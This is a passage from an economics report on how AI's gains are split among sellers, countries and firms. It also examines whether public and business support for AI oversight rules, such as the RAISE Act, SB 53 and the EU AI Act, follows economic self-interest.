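A results page spreads sales more widely. The seller newsletter *AI fees, new badges, faster delivery* cites an analysis of two million search terms in which the most-clicked product on Amazon got about 18% of sales.

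In 2026 there was still little evidence on what AI assistants charge sellers. The newsletter also reports Todd Welch's argument that charging transaction fees while AI shopping is a small share of online traffic could slow its adoption, compared with platforms that subsidise growth. If he is right, fees that are low today may rise later.

The marketplace may also own the shopper's AI assistant. Caijing reports that Alibaba connected its Qwen assistant to Taobao shortly before the June 2026 shopping festival. Alibaba owns the marketplace, the sellers' AI tools and the shopper's assistant, so sellers still face its charges when shoppers use Qwen instead of the results page.

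Competition between independent assistants should help shoppers. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used card records for 174 million US consumers and found that the major AI services keep only 20% to 45% of their paying customers for a year. Egan and colleagues expect competition to limit subscription prices and leave consumers with much of the benefit.

Competition among AI assistants may protect sellers less than it protects shoppers. If a shopper uses only one assistant, a seller has to reach her through that one, however many others exist. Assistants could therefore compete for shoppers with low subscription prices and make up the lost revenue by charging sellers. But they could not let payment decide every answer, because a shopper who keeps getting bad recommendations can easily switch.

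## How the gains divide between countries

The model suppliers, cloud companies and marketplaces that charge small firms are often in another country. Suppose the design studio that saves $30 a job is in Lisbon, with Portuguese staff and clients. Its AI supplier and marketplace are both American. The $2 subscription and the $5 in extra marketplace charges leave Portugal, and the other $23 stays. Portugal can therefore gain a lot from using AI even if it earns nothing from selling it.

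### Where people use AI

Microsoft estimates each quarter the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product. The world average was 18.8% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 17.8% in the first, according to the Thai news report *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (RYT9, 2026). The American, South Korean and Japanese figures below come from *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

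| Country or group | Share using generative AI, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 64.3% |
| Ireland | 49.9% |
| France | 49.6% |
| United Kingdom | 43.7% |
| South Korea | 40.6% |
| United States | 33.0% |
| Japan | 24.7% |
| Thailand | 13.4% |
| Global North (wealthy industrial countries) | 28.8% |
| Global South (developing countries) | 16.2% |

Richer countries generally use AI more, but there are large exceptions. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* notes that the United States leads in both AI infrastructure and frontier models but ranks only 21st in AI use. Japan is below the average for wealthy countries, while the United Arab Emirates and Singapore are far above it.

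The gap in AI use between North and South grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 10.6 in the second, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), and had reached 12.6 by mid-2026. The ratio hardly changed. The North's rate was about 1.75 times the South's in late 2025 and 1.78 times in mid-2026, assuming the two groups' shares of the world's working-age population stayed the same. In percentage terms, use is growing almost as fast in the South as in the North, but from a lower level.

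Microsoft estimates these figures from anonymised activity on its own platforms, scaled up to each country's population. It lacks enough data for many countries in Sub-Saharan Africa, so it gives them their region's average, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The estimates are also less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, and Our World in Data notes that they leave out AI built into other software, such as office programs.

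The American figure may be too low. The United States has roughly 220 million people aged 15 to 64, so 33% would be about 73 million users, but Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues counted 115 million in March 2026. Users over 64 explain some of the difference, but probably not all.

Anthropic's Economic Index measures how much each country uses Claude relative to its working-age population, so a programmer who works with Claude all day counts for more than someone who asks it one question a month. Israel and Singapore were among the leaders in 2025. By July 2026 Australia was first, with more than six times the use expected for its population (Tarre, 2026, *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*).

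Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher GDP per person had about 0.7% higher Claude use per person. At that rate, a country with ten times another's GDP per person would use Claude about five times as much per person (10^0.7 ≈ 5). Use also became slightly more concentrated between August 2025 and February 2026, even though American states were becoming more alike. The top 20 countries' share of the sum of every country's use per person rose from 45% to 48% (Anthropic, 2026). These figures cover only Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China, and they will understate AI use in a country that prefers a cheaper model.

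Official surveys mostly measure the share of firms that use AI, so the US Census Bureau's 18% is hard to compare with Microsoft's 33%. A country with many tiny firms can have a low rate even if most of its employees use AI at work.

### From use to national gains

A country can have many users of AI tools but a small productivity gain. In Anthropic's sample of Australian conversations with Claude, 47% were for personal use. Such use may benefit Australians a lot, but it adds little to output at work. In general, richer countries have more personal use and less coursework.

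In *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), a country's gain depends on its sectors' exposure to AI, its preparedness to use AI, and its access to the necessary data and technology. The usual formula for AI's effect shows how these factors combine. Suppose AI can help with 20% of the tasks in a rich country and 10% in a poor one, saves 30% of the cost of those tasks in both, and labour is 60% of all costs. The rich country gains 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 3.6% and the poor one 1.8%. If only half of the poor country's workers have the connection and skills to use AI, its gain falls to 0.9%, a quarter of the rich country's.

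Exposure to AI is lower in poor countries because fewer people there work in offices, and a chatbot can do little for a farm worker or a bricklayer. *AI and the global productivity divide*, a paper for the OECD by Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, names the small share of knowledge-intensive services as a main reason why low-income and lower-middle-income countries risk benefiting less. Inadequate digital infrastructure is another barrier, and Microsoft likewise blames limited access to electricity, internet connections and digital skills.

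Occupation-based exposure estimates may understate what AI can do for existing users in poorer countries. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, Anthropic (2026) asked what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own. The average answer was about 10 percentage points lower in high-income countries. People in poorer countries also tend to hand over whole tasks more often, even after accounting for differences in the tasks. But the survey covers only regular Claude users, who in a poor country are often programmers and other technical workers, so it is weak evidence about the typical worker there.

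Language also affects how much a country gains from AI. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) lists better performance in Asian languages as one driver of recent growth in AI use. This would fit the rise in South Korea, where use grew by 3.5 percentage points in a single quarter. A model that handles Korean badly saves a Korean accountant less time, because she has to correct more of what it writes.

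The study by Bick, Blandin and colleagues suggests that management can explain some of the differences between countries with similar incomes and internet access. Better internet access would not change how firms are run.

### The comparison within Europe

European countries share many rules and suppliers, so comparisons between them are easier to interpret. Eurochambres, the association of European chambers of commerce, examined AI use and labour productivity from 2021 to 2025. Colajanni reports in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* that adoption rose on average, but large differences remained between countries, sectors and firm sizes. Small and medium-sized firms were behind larger ones in every country studied.

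Colajanni found that higher AI adoption was associated with higher labour productivity. The association was strongest for image recognition and business process automation, and most visible in marketing and sales. Colajanni used a fixed-effects regression, which removes differences between countries that stay the same over time, such as a long-standing strength in manufacturing.

That doesn't show that AI caused the higher productivity. If a country's firms had a few good years, they could have bought more AI with the proceeds, and a fixed-effects regression would still show a link. Eurochambres also has an interest in the result, since its members run AI training for firms and the paper recommends more support for adoption. The study by Aldasoro and colleagues is better evidence of cause and effect within Europe, although it mostly covers earlier kinds of AI.

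### What the IMF model projects

Cerutti and colleagues include exposure, preparedness and access in a multi-sector model of the world economy, in which prices, wages and trade adjust as productivity changes. They estimate that AI's effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than double its effect in low-income countries. Better preparedness and access would narrow the gap but probably not close it, because a country cannot quickly change its mix of industries.

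The ratio depends on those assumptions, and the size of the gains is even less certain. The ten-year forecasts at the start of this report range from 0.66% to about 20%. If low-income countries gained half as much, their range would be 0.33% to about 10%. Over ten years, the low end would be almost impossible to notice, while the high end would add about one percentage point to annual growth.

Productivity normally rises fastest in industries that export, such as carmaking. Wages then rise across the economy, services such as haircuts become more expensive, and the country's money buys more abroad. Economists call this the Balassa–Samuelson effect. The model implies that AI could weaken or reverse this pattern, because Cerutti and colleagues expect AI to have a large effect on services that countries do not trade. If a hospital uses AI to treat patients more cheaply, local patients and taxpayers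 get most of the benefit, whereas a more productive car factory may pass some of its gain to foreign buyers.

### When the supplier is abroad

A few American companies do most of the spending on AI infrastructure. Colajanni puts the planned 2026 investment of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at about $725 billion, several times the European Union's annual budget of roughly €190 billion. These companies' shareholders will receive much of any profit, wherever the users live.

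It is hard to measure how much each country pays foreign suppliers for AI. Trade statistics generally combine AI subscriptions with other software and computer services, and a French firm's payment to an American supplier may first go to the supplier's subsidiary in Ireland.

Suppose a country has no AI industry, but its firms use AI to save $100 million a year, before paying foreign suppliers $20 million for it. The country gains $80 million a year, even though all the profit from selling AI goes abroad. The table varies one condition of this example at a time.

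| | Saved by firms | Paid to foreign suppliers | National gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed foreign models | $100m | $20m | $80m |
| Suppliers double their prices | $100m | $40m | $60m |
| Cheap open-weight models on foreign computers | $90m | $4m | $86m |
| No access to the best models | $60m | $8m | $52m |

The country pays least and gains most with open-weight models, even though they are slightly worse in this example. Without access to the best models, its foreign payments fall by $12 million, but its savings fall by $40 million. A country can therefore pay less for foreign AI and be worse off.

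The split between countries also depends on who owns the firms that use AI. Suppose $40 million of the $80 million becomes profit, and foreigners own a quarter of the firms' shares. Another $10 million then belongs to people abroad, which leaves the country with $70 million. GDP would still include that $10 million, because it measures production inside a country regardless of who owns the firms, but national income would exclude it. If the firms export and cut their prices, foreign customers also get part of the saving.

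Building data centres at home may help less than it seems. Suppose a local cloud company collects the $20 million instead. It spends $12 million on foreign chips and model licences and $6 million on local electricity and staff, leaving $2 million in pre-tax profit. The $12 million goes abroad, and the electricity and staff could have produced something else, so the national gain rises from $80 million to $82 million rather than to $100 million. Chips and other equipment are most of a data centre's cost, so a country that imports them sends much of the money abroad. Local data centres might be worth more as protection against a foreign supplier cutting off access.

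The supplier's home country doesn't gain the full $20 million either. At Anthropic's adjusted profit margin of 10%, the supplier would keep $2 million as profit and spend the rest on research, computing and staff. Some of that spending is economic rent for American researchers and cloud companies, but some goes to chip factories in Taiwan.

Open-weight models have already changed which suppliers people use. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports Microsoft's finding that people in Africa used the Chinese company DeepSeek's model two to four times as much as people elsewhere in the second half of 2025. A free or cheap model is most valuable to people for whom $20 a month is a large part of their salary. DeepSeek had an 89% share in China, although Microsoft's data on China are limited.

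Limits on access help explain that share, since OpenAI does not officially offer ChatGPT in mainland China. Such limits keep fees inside the country and give local suppliers time to grow, but users lose whatever they would have saved with better foreign models. Limits on chips are harder to avoid by switching models, because even a downloaded model needs computers to run on. A chip shortage therefore makes open models more expensive too.

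### Catching up or falling behind

AI could help poorer countries catch up because it supplies skills they lack. A town without a tax adviser gains more from a decent automated answer than a city with hundreds of advisers. Among customer support agents, the weakest improved most with AI tools. If countries followed the same pattern, those with the fewest experts would gain most.

No experiment has tested that, and the evidence from inside poorer countries is mixed. The Kenyan experiment found no detectable average benefit from AI advice. AI tools greatly increased the sales of small merchants on a Chinese platform, but China has good internet connections, its own AI suppliers and a huge online market. SUERF, a European association for research on money and finance, points out that most research on AI and growth covers the United States and a few other rich economies.

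The case that AI widens the gap between countries depends more on projections. The IMF model and the OECD paper both project larger benefits for richer countries, and SUERF's analysis concludes that differences in economic structure and readiness may widen income gaps in the near term. All three assume that most gains will come from office work. They could be too pessimistic about poorer countries if phone-based advice helps farmers and small traders, or too optimistic if AI takes over the routine office work that those countries sell abroad. The freelancers who lost work and pay after ChatGPT's release competed in that kind of market.

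An early lead in AI use may also reinforce itself. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had a conversation success rate about 4 percentage points higher than newer users, after controlling for task, model and country. They may have improved with practice, or people for whom Claude worked badly may have stopped using it. If practice is the reason, users in countries that started late will be less skilled for a while, even once everyone has the tools.

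The experiments measure what happens to people who get a tool, while the projections also estimate how many people will get it and what work they do. The experiments and projections could both be right. A Kenyan support agent might gain more from AI than a Danish one, even if Denmark gains more overall because far more Danes have jobs AI can help with.

Over the next few years, the gap between richer and poorer countries is more likely to widen than narrow, because the countries with more jobs suited to AI also have better internet connections and more users. But poorer countries can fall further behind and still be better off. If income per person rises 4% in a country where it is $50,000 and 2% in one where it is $2,000, the richer country goes from 25 times as rich to about 25.5 times, while the average person in the poorer one has $40 more a year.

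## Whether public support for AI oversight follows economic gain

AI benefits some people more than others, so one might expect them to want different rules for it. According to the self-interest argument, people know how AI affects them and judge AI policy by that effect, so winners oppose AI oversight and losers support it. Oversight here means public rules and bodies that check AI systems and their makers.

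If the argument is right, support for oversight should fall as more workers and small firms share the gains, and rise if a few companies keep most of the money. But the argument can fail at any step. A designer may not know whether AI will raise or lower her pay. She may know, but care more about its effect on the country. Or the policy in question may not affect her pay.

### Four demands behind "regulate AI"

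Someone who tells a pollster that the government should regulate AI may want any of four things: safety oversight of AI systems, such as required testing, incident reports and audits; limits on automation, which slow or tax the replacement of workers; redistribution of money or services to people who lose out; or action against concentrated firms, which breaks up the largest companies or caps what they can earn.

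The table compares a designer who fears replacement with the studio owner whose costs fell by $30 a job. If support for AI oversight follows self-interest, we would expect their views to differ.

| Demand | Example | Designer who fears replacement | Owner whose costs have fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety oversight | Testing models before release | Little effect, unless it delays AI | Later or dearer tools, but fewer faulty ones |
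| Limits on automation | Taxing firms that replace workers | For | Against |
| Redistribution | Higher unemployment benefits | For | Against, if the owner's taxes pay for them |
| Action against concentrated firms | Breaking up large AI companies | Little effect | For, if fees fall |

An owner who gains from AI can therefore want tougher rules for AI companies without contradiction. Polls often blur these differences. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports a 2026 poll in which 69% of US workers backed taxing large companies that replace workers with AI and spending the money on an unemployment fund. That proposal limits automation, redistributes income and singles out large firms, so it is unclear which part respondents liked.

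### Do people know how AI affects them?

American workers fear AI more than its effects on jobs so far would justify. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,000 workers between December 2024 and March 2026. In the last wave, when the question went to both AI users and non-users, the average worker estimated a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Yet the researchers found no statistically significant effect of AI on job adverts or layoffs in the more exposed occupations.

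The fears concern the next two years, so past layoffs cannot prove them wrong. But 20% is a very high average estimate for losing a job to AI compared with workers' other forecasts. In a 2024 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, workers put the chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13%. At that rate, the chance over two years is about 24% (1 − 0.87²), and AI alone would account for most of it. Workers' estimates of the risk from AI also varied widely. Among those who did not use AI at work, the average was 18%, but 53% put their own risk below 5%, so the rest must have averaged about 35%.

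Workers appear less worried in responses to a question that doesn't use percentages. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) uses a Gallup survey that asked workers how likely it was that technology or AI would eliminate their job within five years. Only 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans answered "somewhat" or "very" likely.

Workers' fears are somewhat related to their jobs. Hartley and colleagues found an average estimate of 21% in the more exposed occupations and 16% in the less exposed ones. Among people who used AI at work, those who used it ten more hours a week gave estimates 3.2 points higher on average, even within the same broad occupation. People who used it for programming or mathematics tended to be more afraid, and those who used it for writing tended to be less afraid.

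A programmer who uses AI may work faster and still expect it to replace her, which makes it hard to sort people into winners and losers. In *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, Green, Grant and colleagues (2025) asked British people separately about AI's risks and opportunities for their jobs, because each might affect political attitudes differently.

Specialists' forecasts of which occupations and sectors are vulnerable to AI differ widely, according to a comparison of models in *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026). The public also knows little about the technology. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, Germany and Italy how language models work and offered three answers. Only 24% chose the right one, less than the one-third expected from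 random guessing, even though a correct answer could earn them money.

Many people expect AI to hurt others more than themselves. In EIG's survey of over 1,500 American workers, *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, 24% called AI a direct threat to their own career, while 42% called it a threat to jobs more broadly. People who worry mainly about other workers might support regulation even if they expect to do well themselves.

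### When workers watch AI do their job

The best evidence for the self-interest argument comes from an experiment that made AI's effect on people's own work easier to see. *What if you see it?* (Gallego, 2026) presents the experiment, which Gallego ran with Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig. It covered about 6,000 German, Italian and American workers from 98 occupations with high AI exposure. Some watched a video of ChatGPT performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation.

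The video was neutral on whether workers should be pleased or worried. Workers who felt more threatened after seeing it became more supportive of AI regulation, taxes on automation, trade barriers and giving employees a say in how companies are run. Those who felt more optimistic became less supportive of these policies. Attitudes to traditional welfare programmes changed much less.

Reporting only the average would have hidden most of this. Suppose 30 of 100 workers feel threatened by the video and their support for regulation rises by 10 points, while another 30 feel encouraged and their support falls by 10. Average support does not change, even though 60 workers have shifted their views.

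The split between workers the video made feel more threatened and those it made more optimistic is less certain than an ordinary experimental result. Each worker either saw the video or did not, so nobody can observe how the same person would have felt otherwise. Gallego and her co-authors had to infer who belonged to each group, using a statistical method called principal stratification. "AI regulation" is also a broad term, and workers who want protection for their jobs may not care about safety tests.

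General news about jobs had a weaker effect. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) told people how technology would affect either routine work or white-collar work. They expected this information to raise support for regulation, especially among people who did that kind of work. The average response was modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly in the expected way.

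Together, these experiments suggest that self-interest affects views on AI regulation once people can see what AI means for their own work. A video of ChatGPT doing someone's main work task makes that fairly clear, but readers of a news item about white-collar jobs have to work it out themselves, which is easier for those who understand the technology.

### Many likely winners want regulation too

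*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. In all seven countries, people on average agreed that AI requires regulation. Support rose with income and education and had no significant link with occupation. This is closer to the reverse of what we would expect if the people best placed to profit from AI opposed regulation.

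In the United States, the same groups use AI most. Hartley and colleagues found that nearly half of workers earning more than $200,000 used AI at work, compared with about 20% of those earning less than $50,000. High earners may still feel threatened by AI, and their income does not show that they have gained from it. Support for regulation also rose with age, although older workers use AI less. Even so, these data do not fit a simple split in which well-off people oppose regulation and struggling people support it.

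Lundgren and Tallberg also tested what kind of regulation people prefer. Each person compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals, which varied at random in three ways: whether the aim was safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose proposals aimed at safety than those aimed at innovation.

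That gap understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When the aims differed, the gap must have been about 21 points (12 ÷ 0.57), so people chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time and the innovation proposal about 40%.

People with high education, a high income and a managerial or professional job favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Self-interest could explain this, since faster innovation may benefit their careers. It explains less well why the same people leaned more towards government rules and away from rules written by technology firms. The researchers call this comparison exploratory, so it needs replication. Safety mattered more to people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who were more concerned about its effects on them personally.

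Verasight polled 2,840 registered US voters in April 2026 for *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026). It found that 57% wanted significant regulation of AI, 34% wanted some and 9% wanted little, while 51% agreed that AI would improve their own daily life. Even if the 9% who wanted little regulation all expected this improvement, the other 42% who expected it, about four in five of the optimists, wanted at least some regulation.

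In the poll, 59% of college graduates expected AI to improve daily life, compared with 44% of people with no more than a high school education. A larger share, 78% of all respondents, expected AI to increase unemployment. The poll cannot show how many of those who expected an improvement wanted significant regulation, and that improvement may have nothing to do with money.

People who want regulation also don't always want the government to take charge of safety. When Verasight asked who should be mainly responsible for AI safety, 43% of respondents named the companies that develop AI, 28% the government and 26% an independent body. Some of the 57% may have been thinking of jobs, privacy or children.

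Party differences do not follow gains from AI either. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want significant regulation (65% to 54%), but Bloom and Makridis found that Democrats also used AI more at work. In late 2025, 27.8% of Democrats used it at least weekly, compared with 22.5% of Republicans. Differences in education, industry and occupation explain this gap.

The party gap may grow. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Americans' and Canadians' beliefs about AI's economic effects already tended to follow political divides. Politicians could exploit those divides, and voters might then take their view of AI from their party instead of from their own experience.

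### Political messages change opinions more than actions

Battiston and colleagues tested how well a politician can build support for AI policy by telling voters that they stand to lose. The study involved 11,418 people in October and November 2024. Among participants who read no message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. Other participants first read a statement from a fictitious politician. In the pessimistic version, the politician warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs. A balanced version combined the two.

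The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the balanced one raised it by 4. The optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6. These changes fit the self-interest argument, but people may have been thinking of the country rather than themselves, since none of the statements significantly changed how likely they thought they were to lose their own job. The pessimistic statement added about 11 points in Italy and 6 in the United States, but its effect in Germany was too small to distinguish from chance.

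Support for taxing robots was higher among people who had read the pessimistic statement than among those who had read the optimistic one. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution and for constraints on large technology companies. The researchers defined these constraints to include both stronger regulation of AI and social media and the break-up of technology monopolies, and they did not ask about safety testing separately. Their 64% is therefore poor evidence of how many people want oversight in the narrow sense.

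None of the statements made people more willing to sign a petition. In the group that read no statement, 45% said they would sign one of three petitions. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on that share, while the optimistic and balanced ones lowered it by about 3 points. Only about 3% of all participants then signed one on Change.org. Two months later, in a follow-up with 2,991 of the participants, the statements no longer detectably affected policy preferences.

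Messages in the experiment tended to weaken people's existing views, so optimists became more worried about AI and pessimists less so. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties had said so little about AI. A party that campaigned hard on it could end up with a more moderate public and fewer activists. But the experiment took place in 2024, and a single written statement is much weaker than a campaign or a layoff. Voters may be easier to mobilise now.

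### Do winners support help for losers?

The evidence on redistribution is conflicting. For *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age British people with ChatGPT accounts in July 2023. They all improved an email, judged two opposing arguments and answered questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

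The group encouraged to use ChatGPT became 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to expect benefits from AI, both for themselves and in general. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want government limits on it. These results fit the self-interest argument, but the group also became more supportive of government-funded training, unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs, though the evidence is weaker for the last two.

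Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users expected to do well themselves but saw that others might not. This explanation fits the finding that people worry more about other workers' jobs than their own, but the researchers did not test it directly. The effect also differed by gender. Only men became more supportive of training. Men's support for unemployment benefits rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, while women's fell by a similar amount.

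Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, found that people in Western Europe whose occupations were more exposed to AI were less supportive of redistribution and left-wing parties, and more supportive of the mainstream right. Lall argues that many of these workers expect AI to raise their income without putting their jobs at much greater risk, so they see less need for a safety net.

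The two findings may be compatible because they concern different things. Half an hour with ChatGPT in 2023 could make someone think about how the technology will affect other people, while years in a well-paid office job shape what a person expects to pay in tax and receive in benefits. People in exposed occupations also tended to earn more before generative AI arrived, so a link between occupation and political views need not be caused by AI. The policies differ too, and the clearest effect in Britain was on support for training, which can appeal to people who dislike cash transfers.

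An earlier automation study by Golin and Rauh suggests that the threat of losing a job can also influence views on welfare. Telling workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs changed the levels of taxation and government handouts they preferred, mostly among those who learned that the risk was higher than they had thought. In Gallego's experiment, by contrast, workers who felt threatened mainly wanted new rules for AI. One possible reason is that Gallego's workers saw a video of a machine doing their work, which drew their attention to the technology, whereas the percentages in Golin and Rauh's study made people think about insurance.

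The one consistent finding across the experiments is that people who come to expect a gain from AI want fewer limits on it, and people who come to feel threatened by it want more. The effect is limited, since most people who expect to benefit still want some regulation. Spreading the gains more widely would probably weaken support for limits on automation first. Support for safety oversight should weaken less, because people also want it for reasons unrelated to their income, but few surveys have measured that support separately.

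### Does it matter who else gets the gains?

People may also care who gets the money, whatever happens to their own income. A worker whose pay stays the same might accept AI if the savings go to customers or local businesses, but resent it if they go to a few technology companies.

Polls suggest that many Americans are concerned about who gains from AI. TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is too fast* describes a worry that AI may be better for Big Tech than for everyone else. In a 2026 poll described in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, 55% agreed that technology companies should not be able to make unlimited profits. Nearly 60%, including half of Trump voters, chose help for workers who lose their jobs to AI over incentives for technology companies to keep innovating. The wording favoured that answer,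 since the alternative mentioned companies profiting while eliminating jobs.

Those answers concern redistribution and company profits, so they do not show that resentment of AI companies makes people want safety tests or audits. InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* reports a survey that found support for sharing AI wealth and strong support for federal oversight, but people can hold both views for separate reasons.

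*Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest completed experiment, which varied who gained when a single firm automated. It took place in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Some participants read only about the costs of automation. Others also read about its benefits, either in general terms or with figures for one manufacturer. In those figures, the product's price either stayed the same, so customers got none of the saving, or fell by 20% or 50%. The numbers of skilled and unskilled jobs also varied.

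Learning about the benefits made people judge the firm's decision as fairer, and the size of the price cut mattered to them. But this information had no significant effect on their support for any of eight policies, including retraining, a basic income and a tax on automation. None of the policies concerned safety oversight, and the experiment did not compare large firms with small ones or with AI suppliers.

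In a newer, more relevant trial, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to tell half of about 1,500 participants that AI may raise the returns from owning businesses, shares, software and data centres, and that wealthier households own most of these assets. Participants see this information only after answering the questions on AI regulation, so the trial can show whether it affects support for taxing capital, but not support for regulating AI. A Japanese trial, *Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution*, tells people how many workers have jobs exposed to AI, but not who profits from it.

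No completed study appears to have told people either that large firms, that small firms or that AI companies get the gains, and then measured support for AI oversight. A proper test would randomly assign people to read one of these versions and ask about all four demands separately. It would also have to control for how people expect to fare themselves, since a shop owner who reads that small firms are benefiting may conclude that she will too.

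The idea that concentrated gains increase support for oversight is an untested inference. It is plausible because people who distrust a company's profits may also distrust its safety claims. But they might equally call for higher taxes or for breaking up the company, without considering whether its models should be tested.

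## How large and small firms line up on AI oversight rules

A company with money at stake can hire lobbyists, propose changes to bills and pay for election advertising, while a voter who wants AI companies to test their models may do no more than tell a pollster. Whether a company acts depends mostly on how much it individually stands to gain or lose.

### Few large stakes and many small ones

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why a few large firms can out-lobby many small ones, even when the small firms have more at stake in total. Suppose a testing rule would cost three model suppliers $100 million a year each and save ten million small firms $50 a year each in problems with faulty AI. The small firms would gain $500 million and the suppliers would lose $300 million. But each supplier can sensibly spend tens of millions to stop the rule, while a café owner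 won't give up an afternoon for $50, especially since she would get the money anyway if other owners fought for the rule.

Large groups still form associations. According to Olson, this is because associations sell something only members can get, such as cheap insurance or legal advice, and use the dues to pay for lobbying. Members who joined for the insurance have little reason to check what the association tells legislators about AI.

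### When a firm gains from a rule that costs it money

George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation, partly because the state can keep new competitors out. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a firm can gain even from a rule that raises its own costs, if the rule raises its rivals' costs sufficiently more.

In the earlier pricing example, each of the four design studios spends $100 on a job, charges $120 and earns $400 a month. Suppose one of them belongs to a large group with its own compliance department.

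| What the rule adds to the cost of a job | Price | Monthly profit, group's studio | Monthly profit, each other studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $120 | $400 | $400 |
| $20 at every studio | $136 | $256 | $256 |
| $5 at the group's studio, $20 at the others | $133 | $784 | $169 |
| $20 at the group's studio only | $124 | $16 | $576 |

When a rule is cheap for the group to comply with and expensive for other studios, the price rises by $13 and the group's cost rises by only $5, so the group should lobby for the rule. It should lobby against a rule that costs every studio the same, and hardest against one that applies only to the group.

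Much compliance work costs about the same however much a firm sells. A bill of $500,000 a year is half the revenue of a firm that takes in $1 million, but 0.05% of the revenue of one that takes in $1 billion. The small firm would probably close. A fixed cost doesn't raise prices until some firms leave the market, so the large firm gains only if smaller rivals close or never open. It is better off with no rule if it has no small rivals that threaten it, or if the rule would mainly delay its own newest product.

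### Size thresholds in current AI laws

Small firms usually don't have to pay compliance costs under the main American laws on frontier models (the most capable ones), although the fixed-cost argument is based on the assumption that they do.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer of such a model counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework. Smaller developers of these models must still publish a report on each model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

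California's SB 53 uses the same two thresholds. It has been in force since January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect in 2027.

A $500,000 compliance cost is 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company covered, which has revenue of $500 million. Even if the full set of duties cost ten times as much, that company would pay 1% of its revenue. The threshold is therefore far above the size at which fixed costs would force a firm to close. The fines are also small for these companies. New York can charge up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic took in $1 million about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026.

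An earlier version of the RAISE Act, which Mondaq describes, defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. A startup that spent that much of its investors' money on training before it had any customers would have met that definition. Under the revenue test, it has only the lighter duties until its revenue reaches the threshold.

New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement, renew it at least every two years, and pay a "required share" (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). This resembles a licence, the kind of rule Stigler thought industries wanted, except that it applies only to companies that are already large.

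The European Union's AI Act regulates AI by use as well as by computing power, so even a ten-person company that sells software for screening job applicants can have extensive duties. To ease the burden on small and medium-sized firms, the Act offers them simpler technical documentation, lower fees for conformity checks, and free priority access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised schemes for testing products). In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending much of this relief to firms with up to 750 employees.

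Fines under the Act also depend on company size. For most violations, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small ones, so a firm with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €30,000. The lower cap limits a small firm's fines, but the firm still has to do the paperwork. The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of its developer's revenue.

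### Evidence from data protection law

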